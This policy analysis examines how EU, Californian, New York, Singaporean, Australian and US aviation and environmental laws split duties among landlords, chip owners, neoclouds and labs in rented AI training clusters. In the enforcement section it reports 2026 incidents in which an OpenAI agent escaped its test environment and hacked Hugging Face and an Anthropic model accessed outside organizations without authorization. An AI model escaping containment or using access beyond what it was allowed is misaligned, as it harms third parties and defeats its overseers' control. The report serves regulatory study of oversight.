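The lab passes the EU threshold on the third day of the main run, and its EU total is 10.8 × 10²⁵. Under the two state laws, the total is 10.8 × 10²⁵ if the computing used to generate training data counts and 8.9 × 10²⁵ if it doesn't, so the answer determines whether the lab passes the 10²⁶ threshold. Both state laws count the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications", but don't mention the computing used to generate training data. In the EU, that computing can count even for data the lab threw away, if the lab generated the data in order to select the best examples.

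None of the three neoclouds supplied 10²⁶ operations, so a law that bound only hosts supplying that many to one customer would miss this model. The first neocloud's bill would also overstate its part in the training, because it would include the safety tests.

The number format also affects the timing. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and the states count "integer or floating-point operations" without distinguishing between them. If the lab trained at 8 bits and got twice the speed, the example cluster would reach 10²⁶ in about two weeks.

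The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. The states specify neither a method nor a margin. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Records from the neoclouds would be an obvious way to check, but someone would need the legal power to collect them from all three.

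### What the lab must disclose before and after training

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10²⁵ operations. Labs allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. If a lab waited until it had passed the threshold and then used the full two weeks, the example cluster could perform another 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations before the notice arrived.

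The guidelines call for the estimate and the method behind it, but not the host's name. New York's required disclosure statement covers the lab's offices in the state, its major owners and its contacts. The lab must renew it when ownership of a model changes, but moving the model to another company's cluster isn't a listed reason for renewal. California's public reports on new models cover topics such as intended uses and risk assessments. A regulator could therefore have all this information without knowing which building houses the cluster.

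New York could fix this most easily. The office that administers the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting requirements that help safety and transparency. Requiring each lab to list its clusters and their operators seems to fit, and would need no new power over the neoclouds.

### Protecting weights in someone else's building

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure". A lab that rents its cluster has this duty even though other companies own the infrastructure. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the main training run, so the lab can't wait until release to secure the infrastructure.

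The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how a model provider can comply with the AI Act. Its security measures include keeping a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, and running them inside trusted execution environments where appropriate. They also include limiting data center access to people who need it and inspecting the sites for intruders and unauthorized devices. A lab may use other measures that achieve the same goals. Because the code is for model providers, a lab that signs it and rents its cluster has to obtain the physical protections from its landlord and neocloud by contract.

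California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", which includes a neocloud's technicians. Neither law sets a minimum level of security, but a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so its promises about hosts are legally enforceable.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to documenting how its models would meet its ASL-3 security standard even when deployed in a third party's environment. "Deployed" clearly covers serving a finished model from rented servers, but it's less clear whether it covers training one there. If a framework with this wording applied in California, poor security at a neocloud could put the lab in breach, although the neocloud would face no penalty under SB 53.

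The lab can supply only some of the protection itself.

| Protection | Company that can supply it in the example cluster |
|---|---|
| Encryption keys, user accounts and a register of every copy of the weights | Lab |
| Limits on outgoing traffic that an intruder on the lab's servers cannot turn off | Neocloud |
| Secure firmware and management controllers | Neocloud, unless the lab has taken them over |
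| Destruction of failed disks | Neocloud |
| Background checks on people who enter the hall | Neocloud and landlord, each for its own staff |
| Guards, cameras and visitor records | Landlord |

The neocloud's share matters, for example, in limiting outgoing traffic. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it over a 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, giving someone a reasonable chance of noticing. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had started to limit outgoing traffic in this way. An intruder with administrator rights on the lab's servers could remove a limit set there, but not one that the neocloud enforces on its own network equipment. The limit can also get in the lab's way, since it needs fast connections to move its model between clusters.

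Trusted execution environments can hide the weights from the host's software, but hardware makers generally don't promise protection against an attacker with physical access to the machine. TEE.fail, an attack published in 2025, uses inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from these environments. The lab therefore still depends on the host to control who enters the data hall.

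### Who has to report a theft?

In California and New York, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. A lab whose unreleased model was copied to a foreign server might not have to report the theft under either law for months, if at all. The stricter EU code calls for a first report within five days of a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights.

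The deadline for reporting an incident depends on when the lab learns of it. New York gives the lab 72 hours from when it determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one did. California allows 15 days from discovery. If the neocloud found an intruder in its management network and took a month to tell the lab, the lab's reporting period might not start until it was told. In the EU, the neocloud would probably have to report the intrusion under NIS2, the cybersecurity directive. Neither state law gives the neocloud a similar duty.

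Members of the public can also report incidents in both states, so a technician at a neocloud could report one. But SB 53's whistleblower protections restrict what a frontier developer may do to its "covered employees", and the technician works for another company. A confidentiality clause like the one in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI would make such a report risky.

The RAISE Act lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, so after a theft, the lab could blame its neocloud. That argument wouldn't excuse the lab for breaking its own framework, and the attorney general's penalties under the act apply only to large developers.

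### Could a regulator demand logs, entry or a halt from the host?

In the EU, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply to providers. Its AI Office can demand information and access to a model, and can request that a provider reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from the market. A regulation on how it conducts evaluations took effect on August 10, 2026, and covers the technical means providers must use to grant access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that under the draft regulation, this access could extend to "hosting infrastructure".

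If the final regulation allows it, the lab could give evaluators an account on its rented servers. But it would need the landlord's and neocloud's cooperation to let them into the data hall, and it could not hand over records from switches it doesn't run.

The AI Office may also be able to enter a rented cluster through its powers over the lab's products. The July 2026 amendments made it solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A lab's chatbot is usually such a system. EU product law lets market surveillance authorities enter premises that a business "uses" for its trade, and the original AI Act gave the AI Office those authorities' powers over such systems. A lab arguably uses the rented hall where its chatbot runs, even though it doesn't own the hall. The Office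 would find it much harder to use this power to inspect a training run for a model that isn't yet in any product.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't provide for inspections of data centers. A state attorney general who sued a lab could probably subpoena the neocloud's records, but that would come long after the event. The RAISE Act forbids a large developer to operate in New York without a current disclosure statement, and sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" without one. The penalty is probably meant only for developers, since only they have to file the statement. But the act never defines "large frontier model", and one could argue that a neocloud "operates" the models on its servers.

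None of the three laws explicitly lets a regulator order the neocloud to switch off the cluster, so a demand from the lab's regulator probably wouldn't let the neocloud suspend service under a contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI. Withdrawing a model from the EU market wouldn't stop the lab from training a successor on the same machines.

### The Commission questioned the labs first

The first real use of the EU's powers concerned two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. During another test, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

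OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests went to providers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the two labs' replies in early December and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

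Starting with the labs makes sense because they know what the agents were told to do and what the tests were for. It is also practical for a small regulator. According to the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety, and they could hardly investigate every company in a layered lease.

But the Commission also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On a rented cluster, the answer depends partly on the neocloud. If its staff configure the switches, they help determine whether a test server can reach the internet, and their traffic records would show when an agent got out and how much data it sent. Those records would be useful for checking the lab's own account, but the AI Office would probably have to ask the lab to obtain them.

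Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That view fits the Commission's guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle starts at the main training run. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the court read the exclusion broadly, a lab could train and test an unreleased model on the Finnish cluster without duties under the Act's model rules. The neocloud's general cybersecurity duties would then be the main protection for the model's weights.

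### When the chip owner is also a frontier developer

At Colossus, Anthropic's host is SpaceX, which is almost certainly a large frontier developer itself and so already answers to AI regulators. But SpaceX's duties under SB 53 cover very little of what happens to Anthropic's models, because a developer's framework applies to its own frontier models and it reports incidents involving its own models. If a SpaceX technician stole Anthropic's weights and someone died as a result, Anthropic would have to report the theft and SpaceX would not.

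The EU's rules divide the site in a similar way, treating SpaceX as the provider of Grok and Anthropic as the provider of Claude. xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU code before SpaceX absorbed it, but that commitment covered only xAI's own models. At Colossus II, which both companies use, the measures that protect Grok's physical infrastructure may also protect Claude, because the two probably share guards and entrances. Anthropic has all of the first Colossus site, so SpaceX may have no model of its own to protect there.

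A host that also competes with its tenant has an unusual reason to want the tenant's model weights, and its staff already have access to the building. Anthropic therefore needs to encrypt its weights and control the keys itself more than it would if it rented from a neocloud that makes no models. The same concern could arise at New Carlisle, where Amazon owns the data center Anthropic uses and also develops models.

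The duties pass to another company when the computing capacity does. If SpaceX ended the rental and used the GPUs for Grok, SpaceX's own framework would cover the work on those machines, even though the chips, building and staff had stayed the same. Anthropic would still have to make sure it had left no readable copy of its weights on the disks.

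## How do other laws decide who is in control when owner and user differ?

Existing laws assign responsibility in several ways when an asset's owner and user are different companies. Singapore requires the user of a critical computer system to obtain binding promises from its owner. Australia gives owners and operators separate duties. American aviation rules hold whoever directs the flight responsible, while American environmental law can hold both a site's owner and its operator liable. The Singaporean and Australian laws can cover some computing clusters directly. The aviation and environmental rules are more useful as models, because courts and regulators have spent decades applying them to leases and corporate groups.

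### Singapore: the user answers for a system it does not own

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act of 2018 originally regulated the owners of critical computer systems, which left a gap when, for example, a bank relied on a supplier's system. The Parliament of Singapore's *Cybersecurity (Amendment) Bill* (2024) filled that gap by adding Part 3A, which took effect on October 31, 2025, according to CMS's *Key Amendments to Singapore’s Cybersecurity Regime to come into effect*. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists more detailed regulations as in force since July 13, 2026.

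Under the bill, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity can designate a company whose essential service depends on a computer system it doesn't own, if losing the system would have a "debilitating effect" on the service in Singapore. The system itself can be in another country. The designated company must obtain a legally binding commitment from the system's owner to:

- supply information on the system's design, configuration and security on request, and report material changes within 30 days;
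- maintain any security standards that the government prescribes;
- report any change in legal or beneficial ownership within seven days;
- report security incidents;
- arrange an audit at least every two years and a risk assessment every year.

If the owner won't sign, the Commissioner can order the designated company to stop using the system. Disobeying that order can bring a fine of up to S$100,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Part 3A gives the Commissioner this power over the user and leaves the user to deal with the owner.

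The bill also deals with confidentiality clauses like the one in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI. A designated company cannot cite a contract to withhold information the Commissioner demands, and it does not breach the contract if it discloses the information carefully and in good faith. This protects only the designated company, so an owner, or a contractor working for the owner, would still need permission to disclose information.

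The "owner" of a physical machine is its legal owner, but the "owner" of a virtual machine is whoever has "exclusive control", which means running the machine and having the right and ability to configure its security. Rahmat Lim's *Amendments to Cybersecurity Act 2018 to update provisions* explains that the supplier of the underlying hardware is therefore not responsible for a critical virtual system, since that hardware is easy to replace.

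This distinction would have odd results in the example cluster. Singapore's list of essential services includes banking, energy and healthcare but not training AI models, so suppose legislators added frontier AI and the Commissioner designated the lab. On bare metal, the special-purpose company owns the machines, so the lab would have to get promises about security standards and incident reports from a company with no engineers and no passwords. The special-purpose company could sign and then hire the neocloud to do the work, but the neocloud would have promised the lab nothing under Part 3A.

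If the neocloud rented out the same GPUs as virtual machines, the lab would probably be the owner. The Commissioner would then regulate the lab directly, and no one else would have to make promises. The lab could also create virtual machines on its bare-metal servers, and the "owner" of the chips would then depend on whether the Commissioner designated the virtual system or the physical one.

Singapore also plans a binding code that would require the owners of critical systems that run in the cloud to ensure that their cloud providers have adequate safeguards, Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats*.

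### Singapore's newer law licenses the landlord

In October 2026, Singapore's parliament passed a second law that regulates at the level of the building. The *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2026) requires a license to operate a data center of 3 megawatts or more. The digital development ministry's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (MDDI, 2026) describes a further license for data centers of at least 10 megawatts that serve unrelated parties. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need a license for their infrastructure services.

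In the example cluster, the landlord would need both licenses, because it operates a 100-megawatt building that houses another company's computers. The neocloud is harder to classify, because the ministry plans to license infrastructure cloud services that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore, and a business counts as a user in Singapore only if it is incorporated or registered there. An American lab could therefore pay the neocloud hundreds of millions of dollars a year for GPUs in Singapore, and none of that would count toward the threshold unless the lab rented through a Singapore subsidiary. The bill's definition of a cloud service also includes the word "shareable", so the European argument about clusters with one customer could arise here too.

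During the consultation, companies said that duties should match each party's ownership and operational control. MDDI agreed, and said the data center requirements were meant for areas under the operator's direct control, not customers' equipment. Yet the bill makes the licensed operator ensure that all IT equipment in the building meets any energy-efficiency standard, "whether installed by a customer of the licensee or otherwise". The ministry has said it won't set such a standard at first. If it later does, the landlord will be responsible for 50,000 GPUs that it neither chose nor controls, and will need a clause in the neocloud's lease to make the neocloud replace them.

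### Australia: separate duties for operators and owners

The Australian Government's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018) divides duties differently. Each critical asset has a "responsible entity", which reports where the asset is, who operates it and under what arrangements, and may also have to run a risk management program for it. A "direct interest holder" reports what it owns and who controls it. The government keeps this information in an unpublished register, and companies must report most changes within 30 days.

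CISC's *Regulatory obligations*, a guide from the Australian regulator, explains that a direct interest holder is anyone who holds at least 10% of an asset, counting associates' holdings, or a smaller interest that puts them in a position to influence or control it. Under the act, influence or control includes vetoes over the body that governs the asset, the power to appoint key staff, and a say in major contracts, loans or spending. A direct interest holder must also name the companies that can influence it, then those that can influence them, and so on up the chain. When the holder is a special-purpose company, this information is far more useful than the company's own name and address.

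The act covers data storage and processing, but it probably would not cover the example cluster automatically. A processing asset is critical only if its provider uses it wholly or primarily to serve a government body or the responsible entity for another critical asset, and a private lab training models is usually neither. The service must also involve "business critical data", such as personal information about at least 20,000 people, and the provider must know that these conditions are met.

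Providers often don't know what kind of data their customers give them. The act therefore requires a responsible entity that learns a commercial provider handles its business critical data to take reasonable steps to tell the provider. A similar rule could require a lab to warn its neocloud before starting a very large training run, so the neocloud wouldn't have to detect the run from power use and network traffic.

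The minister can also privately declare an asset critical and name its responsible entity in the declaration. Suppose the minister did this for an Australian version of the example cluster and named the neocloud. The special-purpose company would be a direct interest holder because it owns the chips. The landlord would be one too if the declaration covered the building. The lab probably would not, despite its control over the software, because buying a service gives it no legal or equitable interest in the machines.

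The lab might still be an "operator", which the act defines as a company that operates an asset "or part of the asset". On bare metal, the lab runs the operating system and the scheduler, which are arguably part of the cluster. The neocloud would then have to tell the government about the lab and describe the arrangement between them. The landlord, which manages the power and cooling, would fit another category, "managed service provider". Australia's definitions overlap so much that they could cover all four companies, though only one is responsible for the main security program.

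### Aviation: who can start, conduct or end the flight?

American aviation regulations define operational control as authority over "initiating, conducting or terminating a flight". In a "wet lease", the lessor supplies the aircraft and at least one crew member and normally has operational control. In a "dry lease", the lessee brings its own crew and normally has control. The party with control must hold any certificate that kind of flying requires and make sure the crew is qualified.

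The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looks at what the parties do as well as what they sign. Some aircraft owners have tried to avoid the rules for charter flights by leasing passengers a plane without a crew (a "dry" lease) and steering them to a particular crew through a separate contract. If the owner is in practice supplying both, the FAA treats the arrangement as a "wet" lease, which includes a crew. A neocloud's lenders might favor separate contracts for GPUs and maintenance as a way around the EU's Data Act, but a regulator could apply the same reasoning to them.

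For large aircraft, the "truth-in-leasing" rule generally requires the lease to name the party responsible for operational control. That party must sign a statement that it understands its responsibilities, and the lessee must send the FAA a copy of the lease within 24 hours of signing. No comparable rule exists for clusters, so a regulator has to work out who controls Stargate Abilene from press releases and news reports.

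Renting bare metal resembles a dry lease, in which an aircraft comes without a crew, because the lab brings its own software and engineers. A managed cluster, where the neocloud runs the scheduler, is closer to a wet lease, in which the aircraft's owner also supplies the crew.

The comparison starts to fail over who can stop a job. An aircraft's crew can start, conduct and end a flight. On bare metal, the lab starts and conducts every job, but the neocloud can end all of them by cutting the power. The neocloud also secures the firmware and repairs the machines, whereas a dry lessee often takes over the aircraft's maintenance. A bare-metal lab therefore has operational control in the aviation sense over most decisions about a model, but not over physical or firmware security.

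A managed cluster differs from a chartered aircraft mainly in what the people running it know. A charter pilot knows the destination and can refuse to take off. The neocloud's engineers can see that a job is using 30,000 GPUs, but may not know what model it will produce. If a regulator treated the neocloud as having operational control because it ran the scheduler, the neocloud would be responsible for decisions it couldn't see. One cluster can also run hundreds of jobs at once for different purposes, so there may be no single job that corresponds to a flight.

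Aviation law also gives passive owners some protection. Under a federal statute, an aircraft's owner, lessor or secured lender is liable for injuries and damage only if it has actual possession or operational control of the aircraft. An equivalent rule would protect the special-purpose company in the example, since it has neither.

### Environmental law: the owner and the operator

The American law on cleaning up polluted land, known as CERCLA or Superfund, makes both the owner and the operator of a facility liable. An owner can be liable without having caused the pollution, and a private contract does not release either of them from liability to the government.

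The Supreme Court explained what makes a company an operator in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The government wanted CPC International, which later became Bestfoods, to pay for pollution from a chemical plant that its subsidiary had owned. The Court held that a parent company isn't liable just because it owns and controls a subsidiary, unless there are grounds to disregard the subsidiary's separate legal existence. But a parent is directly liable if it operated the plant itself.

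To count as an operator, a company must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution", which includes decisions about complying with environmental rules. A judge must therefore examine the parent's dealings with the plant, not just with the subsidiary. Courts presume that an executive who works for both companies is acting for the subsidiary when dealing with the subsidiary's business. But an employee of the parent, CPC, who had no position at the subsidiary had played a large part in the plant's environmental affairs. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to consider what that employee had done.

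The words "specifically related to pollution" are the most useful part of the test for a rented cluster, because they define the operator by the harm that the law addresses. If legislators replaced "pollution" with another harm, the operator could change. For sudden drops in electricity demand, the operator would be the landlord, and perhaps the lab. For theft of a model's weights, it would be the lab and the neocloud, which both make security decisions. For the training of a dangerous model, it would be the lab alone. If a statute used "operator" without naming the activity, a court would have to guess which of these companies it covered.

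*Bestfoods* would also help regulators deal with corporate groups. A neocloud often sets up a special-purpose company to hold its chips. The neocloud would be directly responsible because its own engineers run the cluster, so a regulator wouldn't need to prove that the company was a sham. A fund that only appointed directors to the landlord's board would generally not be an operator.

### Lenders that stay out of management

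CERCLA's strict treatment of owners was a problem for banks, which can hold title to property as security for a loan. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough to influence decisions about hazardous waste, even if it never made those decisions itself. Lenders worried that ordinary monitoring of a borrower could make them pay for a cleanup.

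Congress narrowed this in 1996. A lender that holds an ownership interest mainly to secure a loan is exempt if it doesn't participate in management. Being able to influence the site, or having a right of control that it never uses, doesn't count as participation. Taking over environmental compliance or day-to-day management does. After foreclosing, the lender can keep the business running, but it must try to sell or re-lease the property as soon as commercially reasonable.

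The exemption can also cover a company that leases out equipment as a form of financing, as long as the company did not initially choose the equipment and does not control its daily operation or maintenance. The example's special-purpose company may well meet that test if the neocloud picked the GPUs. The law would then treat the special-purpose company as a lender, even though it legally owns the GPUs.

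Australia's act exempts an interest that a lender holds solely as security or as a result of enforcing that security. The exemption also covers receivers and security trustees. It has no time limit and no separate test of whether the lender takes part in management. It would protect the banks in the example but probably not the special-purpose company, which owns the chips outright and leases them out.

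Singapore's 2026 bill makes a licensed operator report anyone who acquires 5% of its shares or votes. A lender can disregard shares it holds as loan security. If it enforces the security and becomes the shareholder, it can disregard them for another 90 days, or longer if the regulator agrees.

These differences would matter if the neocloud failed and its lenders took possession of 50,000 GPUs. The lenders would want to keep the lab as a paying tenant while they looked for a new operator. They might not find one within a 90-day limit. With no limit, a lender could own a frontier cluster for years without appearing in the register. The American approach would give lenders the time they reasonably needed, but they could lose their exemption if their staff made decisions about the cluster's security. Many lenders have contractual vetoes over a neocloud's business, but under the 1996 rules an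 unused veto would not count against them.

### "Common control" and xAI's turbines

Under the Clean Air Act, regulators must decide when to count separate operations as one source of pollution. Stricter permits apply to a "major" source, often one that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Regulators add up the emissions from equipment that is on adjacent land, belongs to the same industrial category and is under common control. Otherwise, a company could avoid the stricter permits by putting each smokestack in a separate subsidiary.

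The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once considered a wide range of links when deciding whether one company controlled another's operation, including shared staff and contracts that made one dependent on the other. In a 2018 letter about a Pennsylvania landfill and a neighboring energy company, it narrowed the test to whether one company has the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air-pollution rules. Being the other company's only customer is not enough by itself.

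The act defines an "owner or operator" as anyone who "owns, leases, operates, controls, or supervises" a source. The definition mattered in Memphis, where xAI powered its Colossus cluster partly with gas turbines leased from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights group NAACP, used aerial photographs to count as many as 35 turbines, none of which had an air permit. The center argued that together the turbines were a major source. Local officials said temporary turbines needed no permit if they stayed for less than a year.

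Leasing the turbines gave xAI no obvious defense, since the definition of an owner or operator includes a company that leases the equipment. The main dispute was therefore about whether the turbines were temporary. Shelby County granted an xAI affiliate a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. In January 2026 the EPA issued new turbine standards and rejected the idea that large turbines are exempt from air permits if they are portable.

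Common control would have been harder to establish if Solaris had placed its turbines on neighboring land, run them with its own staff and sold all the power to xAI. Under the EPA's 2018 interpretation, the regulator would have to show that xAI could dictate how Solaris complied with air-pollution rules. The same question could arise over the example cluster's backup generators. The landlord owns them and is plainly covered. The neocloud would also be covered if its lease included them, while the special-purpose company and the lab would probably have no duty.

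| Model | Landlord | Special-purpose company | Neocloud | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Part 3A, if it covered frontier AI and the lab used bare metal | No duty | Makes the promises, as owner | No duty, but would probably do the work | Answers to the Commissioner |
| Australia, if the minister declared the whole site critical and named the neocloud | Direct interest holder | Direct interest holder | Responsible entity | Probably an operator |
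| Aviation's operational control, by analogy | No | No | Yes for a managed cluster, in part | Yes for bare metal, in most respects |
| CERCLA's owner or operator, by analogy | Owner of the building | Owner of the chips, unless exempt as a financier | Operator | Operator for its own jobs |

### Splitting the chips among several companies

If the investors divided the 50,000 GPUs among 12 special-purpose companies, each would own about 4,170 chips, or 8.3% of the cluster, which is below Australia's 10% threshold. But the Australian test adds the holdings of a company's associates to its own, and associates include anyone "acting in concert" in relation to the asset. Twelve companies that lease their chips to one neocloud under a common plan would probably have their holdings combined. A fund that owned all 12 would also have trouble avoiding the test, because each company in which it holds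 an interest is its associate.

Singapore's rule for licensed operators uses a lower threshold of 5%. It defines associates so broadly that two employees of the same employer count. Investment firms objected that passive shareholders with 5% may have no influence on daily operations, which is a fair point about a diversified fund. MDDI kept the threshold, which it described as common in finance, telecommunications and energy, but promised simpler reporting for deals that do not affect control. The rule would not cover the 12 companies in the example, because they own chips but have no stake in the licensed landlord.

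An American rule on hazardous air pollutants deals with splitting more directly. Dividing the ownership of an operation within one facility doesn't change which standards apply if control doesn't really change. Under a similar rule for computing, the 12 companies would make no difference because the neocloud would still run every chip. It would also have prevented the two-company split that could have kept each owner below the threshold in the proposed American cluster report.

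A cluster split between operators is a harder case. Suppose two neoclouds each run 25,000 GPUs in adjacent halls, and one lab uses both halls as a single cluster over a fast link. Neither neocloud controls the other, and the lab may have no power to dictate how either one complies with the law. Under the EPA's 2018 reading of common control, the halls would count as two clusters. A test based on what the machines can do together, like the November export rule's test for linked data centers, would count them as one.

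### Staying just below a threshold

A neocloud could install 39,000 GB200s in the example hall and leave the remaining racks empty. The cluster's peak speed at 16-bit precision would be 9.75 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, just below the American proposal's threshold of 10²⁰. The neocloud could then add the other 11,000 once the regulator had stopped paying attention.

The Clean Air Act makes this harder because regulators count a source's "potential to emit", which is the most it could emit given its physical design. A company can stay below the threshold by accepting a legally enforceable limit in its permit. The Memphis permit limited the turbines to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides and 9.8 tons of formaldehyde a year. A plant becomes a major source at 10 tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant such as formaldehyde. The limits may be legitimate, but someone has to measure the emissions to know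 whether the company keeps to them.

Singapore's bill measures a data center's capacity in a similar way. Its "critical IT load" is the maximum power the building is designed to supply to computing equipment, so leaving racks empty doesn't reduce it. A landlord might instead build eleven buildings of about 9 megawatts each. The bill covers a "group of structures encompassed within a facility", so the buildings should be counted together if they share a site. The outcome is less clear if they are on separate plots a few streets apart, with different operators.

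Counting potential capacity can also cover too many buildings. The example building could supply 100 megawatts from its first day, but it contains no AI cluster until the neocloud installs the chips. A threshold based on design capacity works well for electricity and physical security, where the building's size matters. If a duty about training large models used that threshold, it would cover halls that may never contain a GPU.

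### Subletting part of the cluster

Suppose the lab sublets 20,000 of its GPUs to a smaller developer for a year. The special-purpose company still owns the chips and the neocloud still runs them, so a register of owners and operators might not show the sublease.

Under Singapore's Part 3A, the result again depends on the type of machine. For virtual machines, the bill treats a change in who has exclusive control as a change of ownership, so a sublease would have to be reported if the machines were part of a designated system. For bare metal, only a change in the legal or beneficial ownership of the hardware counts, so the smaller developer could take over 20,000 physical GPUs without triggering that reporting requirement.

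The aviation rule handles this better because it treats any agreement to provide an aircraft for payment as a lease. A sublease of a large aircraft would therefore generally need its own clause naming the party in control. If cluster leases worked the same way, the lab and the smaller developer would have to agree on who was responsible for the 20,000 GPUs and notify the regulator before the developer had used them for long.

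American environmental cases also show when a court can treat a tenant as the owner. In *Commander Oil v. Barlo Equipment* (2000), a federal appeals court held that control of a site was not enough to make a tenant that had sublet it the owner. The tenant would have to be the owner in all but name. Signs of this include a very long lease that the owner can't end early, freedom to sublet without telling the owner, and responsibility for taxes, insurance and structural repairs.

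Some data center leases, such as the one Nscale's subsidiary signed in Ward County, have several of these features. These features would probably not make the subsidiary the owner under the *Commander Oil* test, but the case shows why a regulator would need to read the lease. The lab in the example is much further from ownership, because its term is shorter and it is not responsible for the building or chip repairs.

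### Changing the tenant

These legal models differ in how soon a regulator would learn that one lab had left after two years and another had replaced it. In Australia, the responsible entity would have 30 days to report the change if the labs counted as operators. Under a rule like the FAA's, the new lab would have to file its lease within a day of signing, and the lease would have to name the party in control. Singapore's newer law does not require notice merely because a licensed landlord's customer takes on a new customer.

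A data center license in Singapore cannot pass to another company, such as a new landlord, without the regulator's written approval, and any attempt to transfer it without that approval is void. If a guarantor took over the building after an insolvency, it would need its own approval even if the private agreements gave it the lease automatically. The transfer would not cancel the original operator's civil or criminal liability.

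Similarly, under CERCLA, the current owner and operator of a site can be liable, along with whoever owned or operated it when the pollution occurred. A computing law with such a rule could hold the first lab responsible for a training run it had failed to report, even after the second lab had wiped the servers. But proving what had happened would require records from the time, and the neocloud's copy might be the only one left on the site.

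## Should the law bind the chip owner, the operator or the lab?

Laws on leased aircraft, polluted land and critical computer systems give legislators models to copy, but writers on AI policy disagree about which company to regulate first. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should bind large AI developers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) would start with the companies that supply computing power. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, want to track the chips. These proposals respond to different dangers, so a legislature could reasonably adopt parts of each.

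### What makes a company a good choice?

A duty to report works best on a company that already knows the facts. A duty to prevent harm should fall on a company that can prevent it cheaply, which lawyers call the "least-cost avoider". Either company needs enough money for a fine to matter. The regulator needs legal power over the company and enough staff to supervise every company in the same position. The company also shouldn't be able to escape the duty by moving its role to a new subsidiary.

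| Criterion | Landlord | Special-purpose company | Neocloud | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows | Power use and visitors | Who bought the chips | Customer, machines and traffic | Models, data and users |
| What it can do cheaply | Little, short of stopping the whole hall | Almost nothing | Stop the cluster or selected racks | Pause a single job |
| Whether it can pay a fine | Often, though the site may be mortgaged | Doubtful, since lenders have first claim on the chips | Yes, unless it loses a major customer | Usually |
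| How many to supervise | Many | Possibly several per cluster | Dozens | Five to ten in the United States |
| Whether the country that hosts the cluster can reach it | Yes | Not always | Almost always, through its staff and equipment | Not always |
| How easily the role moves | With difficulty | By a sale of the chips | By a new operating contract | With difficulty, though the lab can move its work |

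The figure of five to ten labs comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan. Commerce once estimated the number of direct providers of cloud infrastructure at about 25, which is also manageable.

Whether the law should bind the lab or the neocloud can depend on which one the regulator has power over. If a foreign lab with no American office rented a cluster in Texas, an American regulator could enforce orders against the neocloud far more easily than against the lab. If an American lab rented a similar cluster in Finland, the regulator could enforce orders against the lab but perhaps not against the neocloud.

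### The case for the lab

Many of the dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss come from how a developer runs its business, and a host could not detect them. A lab might guard a powerful training method badly, fail to screen new employees for saboteurs, or quietly abolish an internal safety check.

They also doubt that the law should depend on how much computing power went into a particular model. Around the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. The bill almost certainly would not have covered it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators could track the companies at the frontier by their chips and energy as long as progress came mainly from larger training runs, but that other methods now matter more.

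Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore decide coverage by the size of the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. American regulators often supervise banks and insurers as companies because their products also change quickly.

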